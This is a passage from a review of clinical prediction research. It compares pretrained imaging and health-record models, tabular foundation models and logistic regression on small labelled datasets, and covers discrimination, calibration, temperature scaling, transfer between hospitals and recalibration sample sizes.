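Neuro-JEPA consistently beat the simple network, with an average AUROC 3.7 percentage points higher, but the existing pretrained models did not. Neuro-JEPA also beat those models by 4.4 to 6.4 points, which implies that they averaged about one to three points below the simple network. Many earlier papers compared pretrained models only with each other, which would not have revealed this.

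This result does not contradict FOMO25, where the training sets for two of the three tasks had fewer than 25 patients. Most of the public datasets here were much larger, and may have had enough labels for a network trained from scratch to match a pretrained one. The average over 41 comparisons also doesn't show whether the existing models had an advantage on the smallest datasets. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned two of the three existing models but not NeuroVFM, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

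They also ran an experiment with 16 to 256 positive cases per task, and Neuro-JEPA again did best. For Alzheimer's disease in one dataset, its AUROC was about 15% higher than that of the other pretrained models, although all of them performed similarly on that task with the full data. The experiment compared only pretrained models, so it doesn't show how the simple network would have done with 16 cases.

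Neuro-JEPA's results are promising, but they come from the team that built it. Its lead over NeuroVFM was also much larger at the New York hospitals that supplied its pretraining scans than in Boston.

### Model size, pretraining length and annotations

Cortina Uribe, Poulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget*, studied which of these three factors are worth increasing when a hospital pretrains its own model. They used about 150,000 CT scans that a Copenhagen hospital had taken to position patients for radiotherapy. During pretraining, the network filled in hidden parts of each scan. The main test was whether it could then detect a feeding tube.

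Pretraining helped at every number of labelled scans tested, from 2,739 to 19,134. Fully fine-tuned models had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 0.58 to 0.85 for the same networks without pretraining. Longer pretraining also helped, but in FOMO25, models that had trained for longer did not reliably rank higher. The Copenhagen comparison isolates the effect of pretraining length better because it followed the same models over time, whereas the FOMO25 teams differed in many other ways.

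Model size made little difference in either study. In Copenhagen, models with 6.9 million, 24.5 million and 91.4 million parameters performed about equally well after full pretraining, although the largest needed nine times as much computing power as the smallest. Low-rank adaptation performed about as well as full fine-tuning.

The benefit of pretraining varied between tasks. With about 1,080 training patients, pretrained models identified a patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, while networks without pretraining ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. In predicting whether cancer had spread to lymph nodes, networks without pretraining did no better than guessing, and pretrained ones did somewhat better. Results for age were mixed, and every model did poorly on the size and extent of the tumour. These scores come from only 72 test patients.

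The study provides little evidence about hospitals with only a few hundred patients. Its smallest set had 2,739 scans drawn at random from those of 1,332 patients, who had about 33 scans each, so it probably included around a thousand people. The baselines were also vision transformers, which usually need more data than convolutional networks when trained from scratch. A small convolutional network like the one in the Neuro-JEPA study might have narrowed the gap.

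### Ranking and calibration from 1% to 100% of labels

*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on calibration. Koyun fitted linear probes to eight image encoders on six sets of pathology tiles, using between 1% and 100% of the training labels. Seven of the encoders were trained on pathology images, and the eighth, CLIP, on general images and captions from the web. The same percentage corresponds to very different numbers of labels in different sets.

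| Dataset | Training tiles at 1% | Training tiles at 100% | Extra labelled tiles for recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LungHist700 (lung) | 7 | 483 | 103 |
| MHIST (bowel polyps) | 18 | 1,849 | 326 |
| BRACS (breast) | 33 | 3,657 | 312 |
| SPIDER-Breast | 682 | 68,730 | 12,128 |
| CRC (bowel) | 696 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| PCam (lymph nodes) | 2,620 | 262,144 | 32,768 |

The encoders' broad ranking by classification performance was fairly stable. Virchow2, UNI, GigaPath and H-Optimus-0, all pretrained on large slide collections, nearly always needed no more labels than CLIP and two weaker pathology encoders to reach a given macro F1. On the two easiest datasets, CRC and PCam, AUROCs were between 0.88 and 1.00 with 1% of the labels. But every probe trained on 18 polyp tiles put more than 99% of the test tiles in the same class.

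The order by calibration was much less stable. With all the labels, encoders that ranked tiles well also tended to be well calibrated after recalibration. The correlation between the two orders was 0.52 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). With 1% of the labels, the correlation was −0.24 (interval −0.54 to 0.36), so there was no detectable relation. On PCam, H-Optimus-0 had the best AUROC with 1% of the labels (0.982) but came seventh of eight in calibration.

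Choosing the encoder with the best calibration would be just as unwise. With 1% of the labels, CLIP had the lowest AUROC but the best calibration on three datasets. On the breast tiles, its probe put 92% of the test set in one class. It was well calibrated for much the same reason as a model that predicts the event rate for every patient, which is calibrated but can't distinguish between patients.

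These calibration results depend heavily on the probe's penalty, which Koyun held fixed for all of them. When he varied it on three datasets, the encoders' ranking by AUROC hardly changed, but their ranking by unadjusted calibration error became almost unrelated to the original. The difference between using 1% and 100% of the labels also shrank or reversed. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered the average calibration error with 1% of the labels by 0.128. A hospital can't pick a well-calibrated encoder from a published ranking, because much of the calibration depends on the small model fitted on top.

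### When temperature scaling works

TabICLv2's temperature of 0.9 was a default setting. In temperature scaling, the developer instead chooses the temperature using labelled cases held out from training. For a yes-or-no outcome, this corrects the calibration slope but not the intercept.

In PRISM, temperature scaling worked best when the predictions were underconfident, as they were in 252 of the 288 combinations of encoder, dataset and label budget. Overfitting usually makes predictions overconfident. The underconfidence probably comes from the fixed penalty, which outweighs the data when there are few tiles and pulls every prediction towards the average. For H-Optimus-0 on SPIDER-Breast with 682 training tiles, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.465 to 0.020.

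Temperature scaling failed to reduce the error in 49 of the 288 combinations, mostly on the polyp, lymph node and lung tiles. The successes also required many more labels than the 1% budget suggests. Koyun used the full recalibration set to choose the temperature, so 90% to 96% of the labels used at that budget went to this step. In a separate test on lymph node tiles from five hospitals, the temperature hit the limit of its allowed range in 47% of cases when the recalibration set was cut to 30 tiles.

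A temperature chosen at one hospital can also worsen calibration at another. This happened in 16% of cases between the five hospitals, where the probes still ranked tiles well. When Koyun moved probes between different tasks, such as from polyps to lymph node tumours, their ranking was close to guessing and the temperature worsened calibration in 61% of cases.

Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, studied calibration on retinal photographs, pathology tiles and chest X-rays. Linear probes on encoders pretrained on the same kind of image usually had a lower ECE than those on general encoders. Temperature scaling helped in some cases, but models that were worse calibrated before scaling generally remained worse afterwards. Encoder choice seems to matter more for calibration in these results than in PRISM's. But Huang and Razavian did not vary the number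 of labels, and PRISM's results suggest that a different penalty could change the ranking of the encoders.

They also tested conformal prediction, which gives each patient a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Shorter lists are more useful. Encoders pretrained on pathology or X-ray images produced shorter lists than general-purpose encoders did, but the retinal encoder did not. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not shorten the lists.

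The gap between ranking and calibration can be large even with many patients, as a study of CT scans shows. In *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) first fitted logistic regressions to the outputs of five pretrained encoders and got AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.81. They then trained a more flexible classifier on the best encoder, using about 1,700 patients, and reached an AUROC of 0.89 on 733 other patients.

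Its calibration slope was 3.2 and its intercept −0.50. By the usual equation, about 90% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% had metastases, as did about 4% of those with a predicted risk of 30%. The predictions were therefore very underconfident, although Mali and colleagues call them a bit overconfident. Because the ranking was good, recalibration should correct most of the error.

### Predicting a future outcome from an image

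Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, where the infarct, tumour or feeding tube is visible in the image. A prognosis also depends on treatment, other illnesses and chance. Clinicians already know the patient's age and the stage of the cancer, so an image model is useful for prognosis only if it predicts better than a regression on such variables or improves that regression when combined with it.

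*Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images* (2026) compares image models with regressions on clinical variables in 424 patients, with 103 events. A penalised logistic regression on 14 clinical variables had an AUROC of 0.541, and one on lymph node involvement, tumour depth and grade had an AUROC of 0.550. The study's image model averaged 0.642, and a combination of several such models reached 0.70.

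The clinical regression was an unusually weak baseline, probably because the patients came from a trial that enrolled only people with stage III colon cancer. Stage is normally one of the best predictors of survival, but it can't distinguish between patients who are all at the same stage. The regression would be harder to beat in an ordinary hospital population.

The evidence for ready-made encoders is more modest. The study tested three general pathology encoders without changing their weights. Patients these encoders classified as high-risk had events at 1.8 to 2.1 times the rate of the others, compared with 3.8 times for the study's own combined model. These ratios depend on each model's cutoff between high and low risk, so they are a rougher guide than the AUROC.

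In breast cancer, a molecular test may already contain much of what the image shows. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) examined 285 patients, 33 of whom died. Of the encoders tested, only CONCH produced a slide summary that was significantly associated with survival. The summary added nothing significant to a model that included the PAM50 subtype, a classification based on the activity of 50 genes (p = 0.11). With only 33 deaths, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

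In *Mammo-LIFE* (2026), models that combined mammograms with clinical variables predicted outcomes after breast radiotherapy better overall than a random forest on clinical variables alone, which had an AUROC of 0.73. But the clinical model's specificity was 0.50 with a spread of 0.40 across test runs, so comparisons on this dataset are very uncertain.

Neuro-JEPA also did better than the other pretrained brain models at predicting who would progress to Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease and how long patients with a brain tumour would survive. For these tasks, Huang and colleagues compared it only with other pretrained models, so the results don't show whether adding a scan improves predictions made from age and a memory test.

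## Tests at other hospitals and repair with local patients

A hospital with few labelled patients often has too few records to pretrain its own model, so it has to import one. Guo and colleagues pretrained record models from scratch on shrinking shares of a Toronto children's hospital's records. With the full set of labels, linear probes on the model pretrained on more than a million patients' records had an average AUROC of 0.900. The average fell to 0.837 when the model was pretrained on 1% of those records, which still covered over 10,000 patients. With the same labels, boosted trees without any pretraining scored 0.855, and a model imported from Stanford scored 0.880.

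When a model is used at a new hospital, unfamiliar codes and different patients can make it worse at ranking patients by risk. A different event rate makes the predicted risks too high or too low, even if the ranking is still good.

### Stanford's model in Toronto and Boston

Guo and colleagues (preprint 2023; *npj Digital Medicine* 2024) tested CLMBR-T-base, Stanford's record model, on 37,960 admissions in Toronto (median age 7) and 44,055 admissions from MIMIC-IV in Boston (median age 56). The eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, readmission within 30 days and five severely abnormal lab results, such as very low blood sugar.

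They first used the model unchanged, with a linear probe fitted to local labels. They then continued its pretraining on each hospital's own unlabelled records, with the same next-code objective, and fitted new probes. The baseline was LightGBM trained on counts of each code in three time windows.

| Average over eight tasks, all training labels | Toronto, AUROC | Toronto, ECE | Boston, AUROC | Boston, ECE |
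| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.807 | 0.016 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| Stanford model, further pretrained locally | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.848 | 0.005 |
| Model pretrained only on local records | 0.900 | 0.006 | 0.850 | 0.006 |

The unchanged model matched the trees in AUROC, with leads that could be due to chance. That is a good result given that its vocabulary lacked many local codes, so it processed 51% fewer coded events than the local model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston. After further pretraining, it beat the trees by about 0.04 at both hospitals, and both leads were statistically significant.

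Most of the unchanged model's lead in Toronto comes from one rare outcome, severely low sodium. The model's AUROC for that outcome was 0.925 and the trees' was 0.783, but the test set contained only about 14 cases. Without that task, the average lead falls to about 0.01. For long stays, the most common outcome at both hospitals, the trees did better than either version of the Stanford model. This fits the theory that pretraining matters less when there are many local cases to learn from.

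### Where the saving in labels came from

Guo and colleagues then cut the training set to between 2 and 1,024 examples, and made half of them cases when there were enough cases to do so. They drew 20 samples of each size. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last row repeats the results with all labels.

| Training examples | Toronto: trees | Toronto: unchanged | Toronto: further pretrained | Boston: trees | Boston: unchanged | Boston: further pretrained |
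| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.651 | 0.704 |
| 32 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 512 | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.803 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

With 128 examples, the further pretrained model came within 0.01 of trees trained on every label. The unchanged model did not get that close even with 1,024 examples. In Boston, its lead over trees trained on the same examples had disappeared by 512 examples.

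The largest saving in labels therefore depends on having many unlabelled local records. Further pretraining on 1% of Toronto's records did not improve the AUROC. Further pretraining needed 10% of the records in Toronto and 40% in Boston, roughly 100,000 patients or more in each case, before the result no longer differed significantly from that of a model pretrained on all the local records. Many small hospitals don't have that many patients or the computing equipment to do the pretraining.

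The saving is smaller than Guo and colleagues suggest when they describe the 128 examples as fewer than 1% of the training data. Most of the patients left out did not have the outcome, and they add much less information than cases do. Toronto's training set contained only about 64 cases of severely low sodium, so a sample of 64 cases and 64 non-cases used nearly all the available cases. For death in hospital, the sample used about 40% of the cases.

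Guo and colleagues kept the validation set at full size, which also inflates the results with few training examples. A hospital with 128 labelled patients would have to choose the probe's penalty using those same patients. Guo and colleagues also used the full validation set to choose the trees' settings, so it probably inflates both methods' scores more than it inflates the gap between them.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 13% over the trees when labels are few. This is a relative gain averaged over all ten sample sizes, and much of it comes from the samples of 4 to 32 examples. The trees hardly improved between 8 and 32 examples, then jumped at 64. LightGBM's default minimum of 20 patients per group may be partly responsible, because it prevents any split in a sample of fewer than 40. The researchers did not vary this minimum in their search over settings. It can't be the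 only cause, since the trees did slightly better than guessing even with 8 examples. From 256 examples upwards, the unchanged model's gain was 3% to 7% in Toronto and between −1% and 3% in Boston.

### How much better were the predicted risks?

The predicted risks in the small-sample experiment were corrected for balanced sampling in the usual way. With 128 examples, the unchanged model had a lower ECE than the trees in both Toronto (0.008 against 0.010) and Boston (0.011 against 0.015). The difference was no longer statistically significant in Toronto at 512 and 1,024 examples, or in Boston at 1,024. With 32 examples in Boston, the trees had the lower ECE (0.004 against 0.012), probably because they predicted the event rate as the risk for nearly every patient. In the journal version, Guo and colleagues write only that the Stanford model's error was "generally" lower.

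Oddly, the unchanged model's ECE in Toronto rose from 0.008 with 128 examples to 0.014 with 1,024. This may be because five of the eight Toronto outcomes had fewer than 512 training cases, so cases made up less than half of their largest samples. The correction assumes that exactly half are cases, so without an adjustment it would have made the predicted risks too low.

With all labels, the Stanford model was clearly better calibrated than the trees, but the trees were a weak baseline. Their ECE was between 0.011 and 0.019 for every task at both hospitals. For four of the Toronto outcomes, that is higher than the event rate, so predicting zero risk for every child would have given a lower ECE. Recalibrating the trees might have closed much of the gap.

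### A transfer that failed

Jeanselme and colleagues got a much worse result when they tested a Stanford model at Columbia. The model was Mamba, which processes a record in sequence and uses a different kind of network from CLMBR-T-base. They fitted linear probes to Columbia's labels without further pretraining. Across the benchmark's tasks, the imported model consistently did worse than both a Mamba model pretrained at Columbia and the best baseline.

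At Columbia, CLMBR-T-base did worse than the locally pretrained model, which is consistent with the Toronto and Boston results. At each of those hospitals, the unchanged Stanford model had a significantly lower AUROC than a model pretrained on all the local records, by about 0.02. Columbia's local model had also learned from more patients, 4.0 million compared with 2.57 million for CLMBR-T-base. A small hospital could not build such a model, so it matters more to that hospital that CLMBR-T-base also did worse than the baseline. Several differences between the studies could help explain the baseline result.

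| | Toronto and Boston | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imported model | CLMBR-T-base | Mamba |
| Baseline | LightGBM on code counts | Best of four, including XGBoost with lab values |
| Labelled examples | 2 to 1,024, half of them cases where possible | 100 to 100,000 at the natural event rate |
| Choice of the probe's penalty | Separate full-size validation set | Cross-validation on the labelled sample |
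| Further local pretraining | Tested with and without | None |
| Tasks | Hospital outcomes and lab results | Hospital outcomes and 11 diseases |

The stronger baseline at Columbia probably explains part of the conflict. On EHRSHOT, boosted trees given test values and the timing of events matched CLMBR-T-base on hospital operations tasks, where trees given only counts had done clearly worse. The natural event rate also matters, because small samples then contain very few cases of rare outcomes. Differences between the tasks are unlikely to be the main reason, since both studies included death in hospital, long stays and readmission.

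Other transfers by Guo and colleagues show that the choice of imported model also matters. A model pretrained in Boston had an average AUROC of 0.851 in Toronto, no better than the trees there. A model pretrained on Toronto's children averaged 0.782 in Boston, below the trees' 0.807. CLMBR-T-base did better at both hospitals, which may be because Stanford's records cover both adults and children. But Mamba also came from Stanford, and it failed at Columbia.

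Jeanselme and colleagues point to differences in recording practices and patients. Columbia's patients had recorded events on an average of 118 days a year, compared with 29 for the Stanford patients in EHRSHOT. But they had about half as many lab tests, or about 7 per recorded day compared with 60 at Stanford. Mamba has no explicit information about the time between events, so it may have been especially sensitive to such differences. Lab units could be another cause. The researchers had to leave out the public Stanford version of MOTOR because they didn't know which units its training data used, and Mamba also takes lab values as input.

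None of these explanations has been tested directly. With only one imported model tested at one hospital, it's impossible to separate the effect of Mamba's design from the effect of Columbia's records. Running CLMBR-T-base at Columbia against the same four baselines would help settle the question.

### Transfers between countries

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, applied CLMBR-T-base at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to predict how many days patients would stay. When an Italian code was missing from the model's vocabulary, they looked for an equivalent code or a more general one up to three levels higher in the hierarchy. This covered 98% of diagnoses, 75% of procedures and 69% of lab measurements, but only 36% of drugs.

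The unchanged model did about as well as code counts, or slightly worse. In rehabilitation, the best model using its outputs explained 33% of the variance in the logarithm of length of stay, compared with 36% for the best model using counts. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%. Across the whole hospital, the Stanford model's outputs explained about 70%, but much of that may come from identifying the patient's department, since the median stay was 22 days in rehabilitation and 2 days in surgery.

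This comparison slightly favoured the Stanford model, because the counts of earlier admissions included only codes that the mapping had kept. It also used 80% of 81,371 admissions for training, so it is evidence that the model can work in a very different health system, but it doesn't show that the model reduces the number of labelled patients needed there.

*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) adapts a model pretrained on NHIRD, Taiwan's national health insurance database, to Stanford's EHRSHOT tasks, using different numbers of Stanford labels. The gains for several new diagnoses were clearest with few or moderate numbers of labels, and for some tasks they shrank or reversed with more. The model did much worse than CLMBR-T-base at predicting transfer to intensive care. Before adapting the model, the researchers had also trained it on Taiwanese patients labelled for the same kind of outcome.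 It therefore needed fewer Stanford labels partly because it had already learned from Taiwanese ones, which most competing methods did not have.

Researchers can also handle incompatible codes by turning every record into English text. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compares a text-based model with one whose inputs researchers had aligned across hospitals. After fine-tuning on 10% of the new hospital's training data, the two models performed about equally well on average. Using text may save the work of matching measurements between hospitals, but it did not improve predictions in this test.

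### Changes over time

Even at one hospital, treatments, coding and patients change over time, so a model is eventually used on a different population. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained record models are more robust to this drift than conventional models. In that earlier experiment, researchers pretrained models on Stanford admissions from 2009 to 2012, fitted predictors on the same years and tested them on admissions up to 2021. The baseline was logistic regression on code counts.

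The baseline got clearly worse over the years at predicting long stays and transfers to intensive care. In the admissions from 2017 to 2021, the pretrained models ranked patients better than the baseline for three of the four outcomes, all except readmission. But their AUROC fell less than the baseline's only for long stays. For the other two outcomes, they were ahead in later years mainly because they had been ahead at the start.

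Calibration did not hold up as well. For death and readmission, it deteriorated more in the pretrained models than in the baseline, which a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have missed.

### When the outcome becomes more or less common

A tabular foundation model contains no medical records, so a hospital that wants to use TabPFN but has too few labels of its own would import a labelled table from another population. Ebrahim tested this with real patients. He calls the analysis exploratory because he had to depart from the registered plan.

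In the International Stroke Trial, models were developed on British patients and tested on patients from all other countries. The share who were dead or dependent after six months was 80% in Britain and 55% elsewhere. In a sepsis dataset, models were developed on admissions that did not meet the current definition of sepsis and tested on admissions that did. The death rate was 4.9% in the first group and 19% in the second. The sepsis test changed how ill the patients were rather than the hospital, but it tests the same weakness.

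No model's predicted risks stayed close to the observed risks after either change. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.20 to 0.22 for stroke and 0.12 to 0.14 for sepsis, across Firth's logistic regression (FLIC) and the three tabular foundation models. Developing the models on 3,000 patients instead of 200 did not prevent the problem.

The size of the error suggests that the models applied the old event rate to the new patients. For stroke, the event rate fell from 80% to 55%, which lowers the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.20, a drop of 1.19. The measured calibration intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5. For sepsis, the log-odds rose by 1.52, and the intercepts were between 1.2 and 1.5. No model could have inferred from the development table that the outcome would be more or less common elsewhere, except to the extent that the predictors explained the difference.

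Where the event rate stayed about the same, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 kept their advantage in small samples. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's ICI was 0.024 lower than FLIC's when Ebrahim developed both on 200 patients, but the difference was only 0.0005 with 3,000 patients. Calibration could still be poor when the event rate was stable. In the CRASH-2 trauma trial, he tested the models on 74 hospitals that had supplied no development patients. Even with 3,000 development patients, the median calibration slopes were between 0.70 and 0.85, so the predicted risks were too extreme.

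### How many local patients recalibration needs

Ebrahim repaired the stroke and sepsis predictions by fitting the usual intercept and slope to 500 local patients. The ICI fell from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 for stroke and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 for sepsis. The improvement was smaller with 100 local patients. Some miscalibration usually remained, and a sensitive statistical test still detected it in 37% to 100% of the development samples, depending on the outcome. Each population had only one set of 500 local patients, so a different set could have given a somewhat better or worse repair.

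In the simulation, where the local patients came from the same population as the development sample, recalibration often made calibration worse. In the simplest scenario, TabPFN-3.5 had a true ICI of 0.015 when developed on 500 patients with a 10% event rate, and recalibrating it on 100 local patients raised this to 0.035. With 3,000 development patients, even recalibrating on 500 local patients raised the true ICI of FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by between 0.004 and 0.011.

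These results are consistent because recalibration replaces the model's existing error with the random error of the local sample. Most of the random error comes from estimating the event rate. With m local patients and an event rate of b, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(b(1 − b) / m),

and the average miss is about 0.8 times that. If the existing error is much larger than the average miss, recalibration helps. If it is smaller, recalibration usually makes the predictions worse.

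| Case | Local patients | ICI before | Average miss in the event rate | ICI after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke, new event rate 55% | 500 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.018 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Simulation, TabPFN-3.5 developed on 500, rate 10% | 100 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Simulation, TabPFN-3.5 developed on 3,000, rate 10% | 500 | 0.007 | 0.011 | higher than before |

The result in the second row is worse than when only the average miss is estimated, mainly because the slope also has to be estimated, and 100 patients include only about ten events.

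The same calculation explains why 50 patients can be enough to help a badly miscalibrated model. For the stroke outcome, the average error with 50 patients would be about 0.056, which is large but much smaller than 0.20. Fifty labels were so useful to MedJev for the same reason. Before Lee and colleagues recalibrated it, its average predicted risk of death was more than ten times the death rate.

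A hospital doesn't know its model's true calibration error, but it can easily notice a large shift in the event rate. If a model predicts an average risk of 80% for 50 stroke patients, the expected number dead or dependent after six months is 40. If the true rate is 55%, there would be about 27 or 28, a shortfall that would almost never happen by chance if the predictions were right. But if a model predicts six events among 50 patients and four occur, chance could easily explain the difference, and adjusting the model would probably do more harm than good.

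Ebrahim recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients if the development sample was small or came from a different population, but not if a large development sample came from the same population. He also advises against isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can adjust the curve relating predicted to actual risk at many points. It gave the worst results with both 100 and 500 local patients.

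After recalibration on 500 patients, the tabular foundation models were equivalent to FLIC within the study's margins in every simulated scenario that included them. A hospital that can collect 500 labelled patients therefore has little reason to prefer one of these models for its calibration, and can choose the one that ranks its patients best. It could also use those patients to develop a small regression. Whether that would work better than recalibrating an imported model depends on how well the imported model ranks local patients, because recalibration cannot improve ranking.

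## Literature reviews and evidence from clinical use

Well before pretrained models existed, researchers were asking whether complicated models beat regression on small clinical datasets. The best-known answer is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which covers 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that applied both logistic regression and machine learning to clinical data. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and the medians were 19 candidate predictors and 8 events per predictor, so the review mostly covers datasets of the size a hospital with few labels would have.

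### What 282 comparisons showed

The studies contained 282 comparisons of AUROC. Christodoulou and colleagues compared the methods on the scale ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because AUROC cannot exceed 1. On this scale, machine learning scored 0.25 higher on average.

They then judged each comparison on five criteria. The validation had to be sound and clearly described, and both methods had to have the same predictors, treatment of continuous variables, approach to selecting variables and correction for rare outcomes. In the 145 comparisons that met all five criteria, the average difference was 0.00 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18). In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34.

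If a regression has an AUROC of 0.75, a rival that leads by 0.34 on the logit scale has an AUROC of about 0.81. In the fair comparisons, the interval for the rival's AUROC runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. "No benefit" is therefore compatible with an average gain or loss of roughly 0.03, which is more than most of the differences between TabPFN and its rivals on clinical tables.

Poor methods are a plausible explanation for the lead. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was unclear or possibly biased, often because the researchers had tuned settings or selected variables using all the patients, including those in the test set. That mistake tends to help whichever method has more freedom to fit the data. However, the split between fair and unfair comparisons doesn't prove that poor methods produced the lead, because the two groups may also have involved different kinds of data.

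The reviewed studies tested neither regression nor machine learning at its best. Only seven checked whether the regression needed nonlinear relationships. Thirty used single decision trees, which did worse than the other machine-learning methods, and most of the neural networks had one hidden layer. Boosted trees were not among the four most common methods. The review also excluded images and other high-dimensional data. It is good evidence that regression is hard to beat on an ordinary small table, but that evidence doesn't extend to LightGBM, and still less to a model pretrained on millions of records.

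The review had 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, and their median difference in AUROC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression. All 23 were at high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence for or against some researchers' argument that machine learning should outperform regression when there are many predictors.

Fifty-six of the 71 studies did not address calibration, and only one examined whether the model would lead to better decisions.

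### Objections to the comparison

Finlayson (2020), in *Why am I writing this?*, objects that machine learning and statistics are not really separate. He argues that computer scientists coined the term "machine learning" to distinguish the field from hand-programmed approaches to intelligent machines, not from statistics. Nearly every introductory machine-learning course teaches regression. He considers meta-analyses that treat the two fields as competitors misguided from the start.

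Christodoulou and colleagues counted penalised logistic regression as regression. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts it as machine learning if the developer tunes the penalty by cross-validation. A linear probe on a record model, with its penalty tuned this way, would therefore count as regression in the first paper and as machine learning in the second. For a hospital, it is more useful to know how many coefficients must be estimated from the labelled patients and where the inputs come from than to know which label applies.

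Hu and colleagues also object that the review's main result concerns only AUROC and does not explain why the methods differed from study to study. Christodoulou and colleagues had acknowledged the second point themselves and wanted researchers to compare methods on the same datasets while varying conditions such as sample size.

Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 large public datasets to measure how the cross-validated AUROC of logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks changed as the sample grew. Citing this work, Hu and colleagues report that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as regression to perform stably. Even among logistic regression models, 73% of those in a 2023 review they cite had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

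They conclude that hospitals would gain more from better data than from more complex models. The colposcopy study fits this view, since the clinician's verdict mattered far more than the choice between TabPFN and regression.

### Later reviews of single conditions

Most reviews since 2019 have been narrower, and most of their results are again inconclusive. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* pooled 14 studies and got an AUROC of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning. The difference was not significant, and three quarters of the reviewed studies were at high risk of bias.

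Nayebirad's *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* pooled models that predict outcomes after a procedure to open a narrowed coronary artery.

| Outcome | Machine learning, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUROC | p-value | Studies at high risk of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in the short term | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.149 | 70% |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.261 | 89% |
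| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.373 | 69% |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.406 | 86% |

None of these differences is significant, but they all favour machine learning and some are large, so they do not show that the methods are equal. They may also overstate machine learning's advantage, because Christodoulou and colleagues found an advantage only in comparisons at high risk of bias.

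Khanum, Guddattu and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence for machine learning in their review of stroke prognosis, with pooled AUROCs of 0.85 for random forests, 0.82 for XGBoost and 0.75 for logistic regression. But the results varied enormously between studies, and study design and publication year explained part of the variation. If the random forest and regression results came partly from different studies, some of the gap reflects differences between the patients. Comparing the models within each study would avoid that problem.

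These reviews all concern models trained from scratch. For TabPFN, the closest thing is the tally of 21 clinical comparisons, which split evenly.

### The first wave of pretrained record and text models

By March 2023, researchers had published at least 84 pretrained models for health records, 50 of them trained on clinical or biomedical text and 34 on patients' recorded histories. Almost all the text models trained on clinical notes used notes from one database, MIMIC-III, which holds about 2 million notes written between 2001 and 2012 in intensive care at a single Boston hospital. MIMIC-III was also the most common public data source for the models trained on patient histories, although it has fewer than 40,000 patients.

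Developers mostly tested whether their models were more accurate. There was already fair evidence that record models needed fewer labels, but very little that text models did. About half of the text models had not been tested on clinical text. Hardly any developers of record models had released the weights, so a small hospital could not have used most of these models even if they worked. CLMBR-T-base was unusual in being public when it was released later that year, which is why so much of the evidence on transfer between hospitals depends on it.

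### What reporting guidance asks for

Two sets of guidance now apply to clinical prediction models of every kind. TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 items that a paper should report. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether a study's methods can be trusted, using 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated.

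Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should explain how they determined their sample size and justify that it was sufficient. PROBAST+AI's analysis questions cover sample size, overfitting and the leakage of information from test patients into training, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool.

Collins and colleagues recommend assessing calibration with a plot of observed against predicted risks, including a smoothed curve. They treat calibration as part of evaluating a model, alongside discrimination and clinical usefulness. Many studies of pretrained models report only the expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration, which does not meet this recommendation.

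The TRIPOD+AI guidance is less help with baselines. It sets out what a paper should report about the models it contains, so a study could follow it closely without fitting a logistic regression for comparison. A reader can then see that the baseline is missing or weak, but cannot tell how well a good one would have performed.

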